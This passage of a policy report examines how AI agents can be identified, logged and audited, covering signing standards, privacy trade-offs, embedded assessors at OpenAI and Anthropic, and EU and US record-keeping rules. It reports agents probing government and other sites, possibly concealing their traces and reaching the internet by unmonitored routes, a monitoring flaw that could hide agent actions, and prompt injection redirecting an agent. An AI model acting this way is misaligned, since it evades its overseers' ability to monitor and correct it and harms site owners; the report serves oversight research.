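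The investigators could not rule out access to sensitive data, because some of the agents' methods erased records or made them inaccessible. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites* reports that Asymmetric could not determine whether the agents were hiding their activity on purpose, as its headline implies, or working around the limits of a test. For example, a private account on a scanning service conceals what an agent did, but the agent may have opened it only to use the service. The agents' reasoning might show what they intended.

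OpenAI told the Financial Times that most of the activity involved "routine research tasks". The US Securities and Exchange Commission, one of the 55, said the agents had not obtained any private information. The commission could presumably check its own servers, so its statement is better evidence about its site than the public traces are.

People responding to unwanted activity can also destroy evidence without meaning to. Majid and colleagues reproduce a wiki page from 21 June where an agent asked for Australian prescription data and ways to retrieve it. An administrator later deleted the page, as any moderator might delete spam, and the investigators could read it only because another site had kept a copy.

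Majid told the Financial Times that OpenAI holds most of the agents' reasoning, while the affected organisations hold some records. Asymmetric had neither the reasoning nor those records. To establish what the agents took from a particular site and why, someone would have to combine both sets of records, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did in July.

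## Can people outside the company tell which agent acted, and for whom?

The customer whose data leaked has an email with the company's name on it, but the email doesn't show whether an agent wrote it, which agent that was or which employee it was working for. Website owners often know even less. Their server logs show a network address, which may belong to a cloud company that rents it out, and the name of the visitor's software, which anyone can fake.

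By late 2026, a website could link some agents' requests to a web domain if the agents' operators had chosen to sign them. It could rarely learn whom an agent was acting for.

### Three ways to make agents visible

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines visibility as information about who uses agents, and where, why and how. It discusses three measures deployers could take: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An agent identifier shows other people or programs that they are dealing with an agent, and sometimes which one.

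Each measure can collect very little or a great deal, and each depends on someone choosing to use it:

| Measure | Less intrusive | More intrusive | When users run the agent themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | A label showing that some agent took part | A unique identifier linked to the user, the developer and the agent's goals | The user can leave it out |
| Real-time monitoring | A check for clear violations that stores nothing | Checks that combine the activity of many agents | The user would have to monitor their own agent |
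| Activity log | Summaries or samples | Every input and output | The user decides what to record and can delete it |

A monitor doesn't have to store what it reads. Chan and colleagues compare this to a messaging service that filters out harmful messages without recording anyone's chats. More intrusive checks can reveal problems that don't show up in one agent's activity, such as several companies' agents colluding to keep prices high. The paper suggests collecting more data where the risk is higher, and calls for further study rather than immediate adoption.

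All three measures are easiest for a deployer, which can see everything its agents receive and send. When a user downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a laptop, only the user can see all of this. A user can also build an agent from several companies' services, so that each company sees only part of the activity. A careful user might still keep logs and attach an identifier, but someone using an agent for fraud wouldn't.

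Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud providers and websites could fill some of this gap. A cloud provider could notice a very large deployment and ask the customer to prove that it has visibility measures in place. This would miss a single agent running on a home computer, and such an agent can still do a lot of damage with one stolen password. Chan's summary, also called *Visibility into AI Agents*, suggests that a bank could require a digital signature from every agent. But an agent could avoid this by using the bank's ordinary website as a human customer would. If the bank then asked for proof that the visitor was human, a capable agent might forge or steal it.

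### What an identifier can contain

*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed standard, gives an example identifier for an email assistant. The identifier lists the model (GPT-4), the provider (OpenAI), the particular copy of the agent, the user who delegated the work and the purpose. It is valid for 24 hours and allows the agent to read email, draft email and view the calendar, but not to send email. If the company's agent had carried this identifier and the mail server had enforced its permissions, the server would have blocked the message that leaked the customer's data.

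An identifier can also describe what an agent can't do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) gives a hypothetical example of an agent that logs in to a medical portal with a doctor's ordinary credentials. The agent can read only text, so it suggests a diagnosis without using a specialist's video assessment, and the doctor overlooks its standard warning about missing information. If the agent's identifier had listed this limit, the portal could have requested human review of the video.

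The deployer also has to decide who can see the identifier. For a payment, that might be the bank, the recipient or both. In the email case, the customer could quote an identifier in the complaint, which would help the company find the right run in its logs.

### One request, from employee to website

South and colleagues want a website to be able to verify that its visitor is an agent, that the agent acts for a particular user and that the user has allowed the action. Their design extends OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets someone give a calendar app access to their airline bookings without handing over a password. It uses three tokens, which are small digital documents that other computers can check:

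- The user's ID token identifies the person. An identity provider, the service that handles the person's login, issues and signs it.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits.
- The delegation token connects the two. The user signs it, and it contains a reference to each of the other tokens, the agent's permissions and an expiry time or a way to cancel it.

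Web Bot Auth, a draft standard, deals with a narrower problem: how a website can check who signed a request. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the method. Neither design specifies how to combine them, but Web Bot Auth lets an agent sign extra fields, which could carry the tokens. Suppose the employee asks the email agent to look up a customer's delivery on a courier's website:

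1. The employee logs in with the identity provider and registers the agent there.
2. The employee signs a delegation token that lets the agent read delivery records until six o'clock.
3. The agent prepares its request. The deployer's software attaches the tokens, signs the request with a private key and adds the web address where it publishes the matching public key.
4. The courier's website fetches the public key and checks the signature and its expiry time.
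5. The website checks that the delegation token matches this employee and this agent, and that it permits reading delivery records.
6. The website returns the record and logs who signed the request, which agent made it and who delegated the task.

If the agent then tried to redirect the parcel, the website could refuse, because the employee had only allowed it to read records.

The signature works because only someone with the private key can produce it, while anyone can check it with the public key. Small numbers are enough to show how RSA, one of the methods the draft illustrates, works. Suppose the public key is (3, 33), the private key is 7 and the request has the code number 4. The signature is 4⁷ mod 33 = 16, where "mod 33" means the remainder after dividing by 33. The website calculates 16³ mod 33 = 4, which matches the request. If someone changes the request so that its code becomes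 5, the calculation still gives 4, so the check fails. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, and nobody knows a practical way to work out the private key from the public one.

What a signature proves depends on which parts of the request it covers. The draft allows a signature to cover as little as the website's name, the signer's address and the validity period. Anyone who captured such a signature could attach it to a different request to the same site until it expired. In one of the draft's examples, the signature is valid for just over three hours, and the recommended maximum is 24 hours. Signers can also cover the exact page, the type of request and a fingerprint of the request's contents. An auditor would want all of these, because without them the signature does not establish what the agent asked for.

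Writing permissions is harder than checking signatures. South and colleagues suggest that a language model could turn an ordinary sentence, such as "use the project's folders but not the financial ones", into precise rules for the user to correct and approve. They trust limits on resources, such as folders and databases, more than descriptions of tasks, because ordinary software can enforce resource limits. The method would help little if users approved the rules without reading them.

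### What was in use by late 2026

Web Bot Auth belongs to a working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The group's standards were due in April 2026, according to *web-bot-auth*, a post on a personal blog. The group did not adopt the draft *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026) as its own document until 1 September, according to the IETF's history of the draft.

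Companies have started using the method anyway. According to CHEQ, a security vendor, Shopify announced in May 2026 that it signs its bots and agents, and Google began signing requests from some of its own in June. The *web-bot-auth* post adds that OpenAI signs requests from its browser agent, Operator, and that Cloudflare, Amazon's web firewall and Vercel can check signatures for the sites they serve. These reports are secondhand, and neither gives the share of agent traffic that is signed. There seems to be no published figure, so it is unclear whether a typical website can identify most of its agent visitors or hardly any.

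A related IETF draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let operators publish an agent's purpose and how many requests to expect from it. This resembles the "agent card" that Chan and colleagues proposed two years earlier.

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID is mainly useful to the company that runs the agent. It gives each managed agent an identity in the company's directory, much like an employee's account, with named owners, a record of sign-ins and a risk score. *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* (Scalzi, 2026) explains how this identity connects Microsoft's tools for security, access and administration. If a customer complained, the company could use the identity to find the agent's owner, but the customer would still have to rely on what the company chose to tell them.

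Microsoft's security software can also help an employer watch some agents that run on staff computers. It supports four coding tools, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and can inspect an agent's network traffic if the agent provides no better data. Scalzi notes that this was still a test feature in November 2026 and recommends trying it on a few machines first. The software partly solves the problem of local agents for employers, but it doesn't cover agents on computers that no employer manages.

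The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage and has no finished method for companies to copy. In February it published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper asks how organisations should identify agents and control what they can do, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. It drew more than 600 formal responses, and Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* says the demonstration project that should follow is still planned. NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* says NIST has released a summary of the comments and will take further feedback as it publishes new material.

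The best available adoption figures cover identities inside organisations. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as independent identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys, the passwords that programs use. If five agents share a key, a tool provider can tell from its log that one of the five acted, but not which one. The paper doesn't describe the survey's sample, so the percentages may not apply to companies in general.

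### Hidden agents, stolen keys and chains of agents

Web Bot Auth is for operators that want websites to recognise them. Meunier and Major stress that a missing signature reveals nothing about the visitor, which could be a person, an ordinary program or an agent trying to hide. An operator with a bad reputation can also start again under a new web address.

A company can send all its agents' requests through a gateway that signs them, so that the agents can't omit the signature. But if an agent found another route to the internet, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026, its requests would be unsigned. Outsiders would then need the same kinds of clues they used to trace OpenAI's agents.

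Someone who steals an operator's signing key can also produce valid signatures. Web Bot Auth has no way to cancel a stolen key immediately. The operator can remove the key from its published list, but websites may keep using a saved copy of the list until it expires. In the draft's example, a copy lasts 24 hours, so a website could accept the thief's requests for up to a day after the operator removes the key.

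Prompt injection lets an attacker misuse an agent without stealing its key. If instructions on a web page cause an agent authorized to send email to forward a customer's record, every check passes because the agent's identity, signature and delegation token are all genuine. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that a credential can verify what an agent is but can't guarantee what it will do.

Tracing responsibility becomes harder when agents delegate to other agents. The employee might ask the email agent for a delivery date, the email agent might pass the task to a research agent, and the research agent might contact the courier. If *A*₁, *A*₂ and *A*₃ are the permissions of the employee, the email agent and the research agent, each set should fit inside the one before it:

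*A*₃ ⊆ *A*₂ ⊆ *A*₁

The courier can check this only if it receives a trustworthy record of every step. Otsuka and colleagues found that OAuth handles a single delegation well, but no widely deployed standard verifies a longer chain of delegations. Web Bot Auth lets several programs sign the same request, which can show that one program forwarded another's message. Meunier and Major caution that the signatures don't show that either program authorised the other.

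Even a complete chain would not settle who should pay for the damage. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues wrote that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents. An identifier would help the courier work out whom to ask, but a court might still have to decide whether the employee, the company or the developer was at fault.

### The case against making agents visible

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their measures could enable surveillance. If an agent books someone's medical appointments, manages their money and drafts messages to their family, its log is a record of that person's private life. The log may reveal more than their bank or phone company knows, because it combines all these activities and may include the reasons for each decision. Governments and companies could also watch agents more easily than people, since all the activity passes through the deployer.

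Extending the measures to agents that people run themselves would spread the surveillance further. A handful of companies dominate cloud computing, and Chan and colleagues think that monitoring all their customers would amount to monitoring much of society. Even if a company collects logs only to investigate accidents, a thief could copy them, or a later government could demand them to find protesters or patients seeking a particular treatment.

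Identifiers also give power to whoever decides which ones are accepted. If banks, shops and government offices accept agents only from approved deployers, people will have to use those deployers, even if their terms are bad or their agents work poorly in the user's language. A small developer might build a better agent that no useful website will admit. Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, worry that identification makes it easy for websites to discriminate against individual bots.

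The objection is especially strong because the people most likely to cause deliberate harm can avoid the measures by running an open-weight model at home, leaving out the identifier and keeping no log. Honest users would then bear most of the loss of privacy, while the most dangerous agents stayed hidden.

This argument is stronger against universal monitoring than against identifiers for consequential actions. Many of the agents that caused trouble in 2026 belonged to a large company that did not intend to attack anyone, and signed requests might have helped the agents' targets contact the company sooner. Deployers already have access to their agents' activity, so much of the added danger comes from keeping records of it for a long time and letting more people search them.

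### Can the same measures protect privacy?

The simplest protection is to delete logs quickly. Chan and colleagues cite a Google service with a "no-logging" option that kept data for 72 hours. In the email case, the recipient complained the next day, so the evidence would still exist. It would be gone if a customer noticed the leak after a week, and logs kept for 72 hours would also have been gone by the time OpenAI told the Australian government about its agents. Chan and colleagues also want long retention for harms that emerge slowly, such as bias in hiring. Short retention therefore works best for low-risk tasks, where losing the evidence matters less.

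Another possibility is to collect detailed data only in high-risk areas, such as finance or pathogen laboratories, and to put more duties on large businesses than on individuals. This would protect most personal uses. But agents don't always stay within the task that determined their risk level. A scheme that excluded research tasks would have missed the OpenAI agents that probed websites while looking for public statistics.

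Voluntary standards could limit the power of approved deployers. Chan and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that gives websites free security certificates, as a model for a body that certifies agent identifiers. Open-source software could then let people identify agents they run themselves. Governments could encourage adoption by reducing the legal liability of users who comply.

However, a voluntary scheme can be compulsory in practice. If the few companies that filter traffic for many websites began to block unsigned agents, a small developer would have to sign or lose access to much of the web. Free certificates would reduce the cost of signing, but a website could still refuse a particular signer. Chan and colleagues also recognise that malicious users may not take part.

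Decentralised storage would keep the logs away from a single company. Users could hold their own records, or a data trust (an organisation with a duty to act for them) could decide who sees the data. This would make it harder for a government or a thief to obtain everyone's logs at once. But if users held their own logs, a user under investigation could delete theirs or refuse to release it to auditors. An independent trust with the power to release specific records would handle that better, but people would need some way to keep the trust honest.

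South and colleagues describe "verifiable credentials", which let an agent prove, for example, that it may read delivery records without disclosing everything else about the user. A website can check these credentials without contacting a central identity provider each time, so the provider has less opportunity to track the agent across sites. But developers would have to rebuild functions that existing login systems provide, including cancelling a credential.

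Rescorla and Barnes's design goes furthest in hiding who operates an agent. An organisation called an anchor checks the operator and gives it a credential. The agent then uses a zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement without revealing anything else, to show a website that it holds a credential from that anchor. From the credential alone, the website can't tell which of the anchor's customers is visiting or whether two visits are by the same one.

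The website can still limit how much each agent does. Suppose an anchor has approved 1,000 agents and the site allows each one 500 requests a day. An agent that asks for a second allowance on the same day produces the same code as before, so the site can refuse without knowing whose code it is. An operator could get round the limit by registering many agents, unless registration is expensive or the anchor checks carefully.

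This protects privacy well, but Rescorla and Barnes state that it doesn't support auditing or lists of banned agents. If an agent misused the courier's website, the courier would know which anchor had approved the agent but not whom to contact. The draft is also at an early stage and has not had significant security analysis.

Anonymous credentials therefore suit agents that read public pages, where the website's main concern is usually too much traffic, but not agents that make payments or open patient records, where a person who is harmed needs someone to hold responsible. For those actions, a website could require a delegation token and log the identifier and the action, while the deployer keeps the agent's full activity log private unless someone has a good reason to see it.

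## Who should examine the records, and under what rules?

The customer whose data leaked wants someone to check the agent's log, but the company has reasons to keep it private, since it contains other customers' data and may contain evidence that could be used in a lawsuit. A developer such as OpenAI also worries that records of its agents reveal how it trains its models. The choice of examiner affects how much of the record outsiders see and how much of the result becomes public.

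### Four kinds of examiner

A company can audit itself, hire an auditor, let outside evaluators work in its offices, or answer to a regulator that can demand records by law.

| Examiner | Access | Independence | Confidentiality | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company itself | Everything it has recorded | Low, since staff review their own managers' decisions | No new people see the secrets | The company decides |
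| A hired auditor | Whatever the contract covers | The company chooses, pays and can replace the auditor | Contract | Depends on the contract, unless a law requires a public report |
| An embedded evaluator | Up to that of an employee | Some take no fee, but the company chooses them and can end the arrangement | Company devices, agreed redactions | Negotiated in advance |
| A regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Doesn't need the company's consent, but may face political pressure | Legal duties of secrecy | Set by law |

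Self-audit is quick and cheap because the company's staff know how its systems fit together and can open logs without negotiating access. A small firm with one email agent may be unable to afford anything else. But staff may be reluctant to report that their manager ignored a warning, and outsiders have to trust the company's account of what it found.

A hired auditor has seen other companies' systems and has a reputation to protect, but it also wants the client to hire it again. Buyers of audits need some way to tell a brief review from a thorough one. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes one proposal, the four "AI Assurance Levels" defined by AVERI, which former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026. The levels range from a time-limited audit to continuous checking meant to withstand deception.

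Embedded evaluators can follow up a surprising result by reading the code or asking the engineer who wrote it. There is some evidence that they find things the company's own staff have missed. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring from inside the company. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The evaluators had not verified OpenAI's fixes. METR had already found several new vulnerabilities in a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic in March. Both exercises were searches for weaknesses in monitoring, so they provide less evidence about whether an embedded evaluator would uncover a bad decision by managers.

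The main argument for a regulator is that all the other arrangements depend on the company's consent. A company that dislikes a finding can decline to renew the contract, and one that expects bad findings may never sign it. A regulator can also compare several companies' records. However, it needs staff who understand the systems, and governments may disagree about which agency should do the job. In June 2026, the White House assigned the National Security Agency (NSA) to evaluate risks from advanced AI. OpenAI wanted a civilian body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to do it, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). A civilian agency might find it easier to publish what it learns than the NSA, which is used to protecting secrets.

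Developers' fears about confidentiality are reasonable. An evaluator could take what it learns to a rival, and every new examiner is another possible target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its public systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that saw the questions could train its model on them. MINT Research describes a testing arrangement in which Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts.

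Examiners can read only a small part of the records, so it matters who chooses that part. Suppose 1% of an agent's runs contain a serious violation. A random sample of 300 runs has a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If the company chooses the 300 runs, this calculation no longer applies, and finding no violations is much weaker evidence that they are rare.

### What OpenAI agreed in November 2026

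On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce builds tools for understanding AI systems, and Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an output.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Length and payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour, approved staff | Six people for four months, paid |
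| Goodfire | Training runs, through the model's internal activity | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | No published length, paid |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, records of training and test runs, monitoring records | No published length, unpaid |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, researchers | Six weeks, unpaid |

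METR and Transluce may still accept computing credits, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

Apollo's assessment is the closest to an audit in the sense used in earlier sections, because it starts from claims and checks them against records. It covers four claims, which Mowshowitz quotes from OpenAI's announcement: training did not reward models for subverting their safeguards; strong tests do not provoke such subversion; models have not attempted it during internal use; and any reasoning behind it would be detectable. To test the third claim, Apollo needs records of what agents did at OpenAI as well as tests of the model.

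METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is less than METR proposed, which was a broad survey of misalignment. The two organisations also plan a wider assessment of OpenAI's monitors but had not agreed its scope at the time of the announcement.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the task). A follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027 would examine how OpenAI uses these results when it decides whether to release a model. It could show how much of a known fault OpenAI will accept in a release, which remained unclear after GPT-6.2 Astra.

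Goodfire's role is harder to call an audit. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers to use in improving training, though it will also publish some. Mowshowitz compares the role to contract work. Such work may well make models safer, but an organisation that helps fix a system is badly placed to judge it afterwards.

#### What the assessors may publish

Apollo plans two reports, each with a section on the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, but readers may still lack the evidence needed to check them.

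A stricter rule applies to conversations with employees. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that staff saw an alarm and let an evaluation continue, as happened at OpenAI on 27 June. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, perhaps from the alert log. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from having a mistaken recollection published, but it also makes written records more important, because a decision that nobody wrote down could be hard to report.

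Transluce has a different restriction. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

These terms are still better for readers than some earlier ones. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. After the summer test of its monitors, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees these matters for the board of the OpenAI Foundation, can now read the full reports and speak to the assessors directly. The findings can therefore reach the committee even if a manager dislikes them, although the committee is still part of OpenAI.

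### The dispute over Altman's pledge

On 12 September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to bring in outside evaluators with "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, argues in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the November agreements don't provide such access. She said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

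Even Apollo can speak freely only to staff OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an employee can't easily report a problem privately through them. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for security reasons, to protect intellectual property, or because providing it is technically infeasible.

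OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to more employees. This is a fair case for starting with a pilot, but on the published terms, OpenAI had not given any of the four the access Altman promised. An employee studying the same questions could normally approach a colleague without permission and would not have to leave after six weeks.

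Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) goes further and objects that OpenAI has too much control over what the assessors investigate and, in many cases, who joins their teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, but the article criticises terms that OpenAI and the assessors published themselves. Its conclusion that the work isn't independent seems too broad, because METR takes no fee and chooses its own lines of inquiry within the agreed run. Mowshowitz makes a more precise objection that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

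Relations with outside researchers were already tense. Shortly before 9 October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that one of them, Mikita Balesni, said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. In Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI says that all three broke clear rules on sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising concerns. Outsiders don't have the evidence to tell which account is right, but in either case the dismissals may make approved employees more cautious when answering an assessor's questions.

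### What Anthropic has done

Anthropic went further on its own pledge on 15 October, when it announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

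Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over publication, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

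METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

- In the first, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report on these terms.
- In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, apart from redactions that they can publicly challenge.
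- In the third, they have employee-like access and similar publication rights.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom bank regulators place permanently in the largest banks. The comparison overlooks that a bank cannot choose its inspectors or send them away. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs raises another problem in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks have whole teams of resident inspectors, and he thinks six people could spend most of their time just keeping up with Anthropic's documents.

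At METR's estimate of 50 hours per million tokens, six people reading full time for four months could read about 82 million tokens. The Hugging Face investigation involved about 1,300 transcripts. If these averaged two million tokens each, the six people could read only about 3% of the material, so METR would have to rely on samples and AI tools.

It is too early to tell what the new access has achieved. On 20 October and 5 November, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, but it had been reviewing Anthropic's reports since 2025. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* quotes METR's promise that its report will describe the scope, access and limits of its work.

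The access Anthropic gives METR excludes customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. The exclusion of customer data matters most for deployed agents, because METR can study how Anthropic's own agents behave but would not see the log of a customer's email agent. OpenAI's first assessments also concentrate on training and internal use. If a company's agent leaks a customer's record, neither scheme provides an examiner to investigate for that customer.

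### The EU's duty to keep records

The EU's AI Act comes closer to helping that customer, but only for agents that it classes as high-risk systems. Three of its articles set out record-keeping duties for these systems.

Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These records must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and let the provider and deployer monitor the system in use. Article 19 sets the six-month minimum mentioned earlier for the provider, usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, and Article 26 sets it for the deployer. Deployers must also monitor how the system operates, report serious incidents and assign competent people to oversee it.

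Article 12's logging duty is fairly general. It lists particular items only for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, whose logs must include details such as the times of each use and the people who checked the match. It doesn't specifically require a hiring agent's log to include tool calls or the name of the manager who approved a rejection. Keeping logs for six months may also be too short for someone who discovers after eight months that an agent misread their job application.

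Whether an agent is high-risk depends mainly on its intended use. How much autonomy it has, or how many tools, doesn't settle the question.

| What the agent does | High-risk? | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks job applicants | Yes, as a listed use in employment | 2 December 2027 |
| Assesses whether a person can repay a loan | Yes, as a listed use in essential services | 2 December 2027 |
| Controls a safety function in a medical device that needs outside approval | Yes, under the rules for regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
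| Answers customers' emails, writes code or manages a calendar | Usually not | None |
| Runs in a developer's tests before release | Generally exempt as research or testing | None |

In 2026, the EU postponed the start dates set in the original Act. An agent in a listed area can fall outside the rules if it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, such as converting applications to a common format. This exception doesn't apply if the agent profiles people.

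An agent's legal status can change after a company buys it. If the company in the email example started using its agent to rank job applicants, a use the developer never intended, Article 25 would make the company the provider of a high-risk system. The company would then be responsible for logging functions that perhaps only the scaffold's developer could add. This change is easy to make with a general-purpose agent, because an employee can give it a new job by typing a sentence.

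Under the Act, providers check their own compliance for most of the listed uses before they sell the system, and authorities can later demand the logs. Breaches of these duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These articles would not help the customer in the email example, because answering email is not usually a high-risk use. The record duties would also not have covered most of the agents in the 2026 incidents, because those agents were in training or testing. The Act has separate duties for the most capable models, which require serious incidents to be reported but do not require a log of every agent run.

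### The American instruments

In the United States, the main instruments concern developers, and they reach the activity of agents only indirectly.

| Instrument | Legal force | What an examiner looks at | Does it reach agent activity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary | A developer's safety controls | Only if the assessor tests those controls against agent records |
| Illinois SB 315 | State law, with annual audits from 2028 | Mainly a developer's safety policies and whether it follows them | Only where those policies cover agents |
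| California AB 1405 | State legislation | The auditors themselves | No |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. In a statement quoted by ITPro, OpenAI said the November assessments support its commitment under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. An assessor of these controls might read the policy for monitoring agents and confirm that a team is responsible for it, or might replay a thousand agent runs and count the violations that the monitoring missed. Only the second kind of assessment would show whether the monitoring works. The accord is voluntary, so a company that chose the first kind would face no legal penalty.

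Illinois's SB 315 makes audits a recurring duty. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that OpenAI's proposed federal framework would write SB 315 into national law along with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The California and New York laws require developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. An auditor checking a safety framework may still need to examine agent records. If a developer promises to monitor all internal agents, the auditor has to check the share it actually monitors, as METR did at OpenAI. Without such a promise, the auditor has no obvious reason to open the logs. The company with the email agent is outside the scheme because it only deploys someone else's model.

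California's AB 1405 provides for a register of AI auditors. In 2026, OpenAI announced its support for the bill and for SB 813, which concerns the wider infrastructure for independent safety assessments. A register can help a company avoid an unqualified auditor and give people somewhere to complain about a bad one, but it doesn't require the company to commission an audit or keep a particular log.

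A developer could therefore pass an Illinois audit with an excellent policy while one of its customers runs an agent that keeps no useful records. Legislators could partly fix this by requiring deployers to keep action logs wherever an agent makes payments or handles sensitive data. Keeping logs would burden many small firms, so a requirement based on the stakes of the task would be easier to justify than one for every agent.

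### Standards an auditor could use

An auditor needs a standard for what a log should contain. Without one, two competent auditors could reach different verdicts on the same email agent because one expected an approval field and the other didn't.

The most relevant international project is ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging, which became a draft international standard in 2025. It sets out common logging capabilities and a way to organise the information in the logs. It covers AI systems in general, so an auditor of agents would still have to decide how to treat a hand-off to another agent or a tool call that a gate had blocked. European standards bodies are also preparing standards to support the AI Act. Providers have a strong incentive to follow any that the EU formally recognises, because a provider that does so is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Delays to these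 standards were one reason the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

Companies can already seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. It covers how a company assigns responsibility, assesses risks and reviews its work. A certificate is evidence that the company has a process for keeping logs, but it doesn't show that the log of a particular run is complete.

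NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative, which began in February 2026, covers agents' security, their identity and how they work together. It supports industry in developing standards and has not yet produced a test for audit logs. OpenTelemetry's trace format is more detailed but also unfinished.

Standards for examiners are also at an early stage. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's terms come close to this, but Apollo's agreement with OpenAI falls short on private interviews. METR has also tried applying one process to several companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined whether their internal agents could start running without permission.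 METR said the companies gave it more non-public information and editorial independence than in earlier evaluations.

Until an international logging standard for agents exists, an auditor can list the fields that each of the deployer's own rules requires, as Nian and colleagues' framework suggests, and check whether the records from a sample of runs contain them. Meanwhile, a regulator could publish such lists for common uses.
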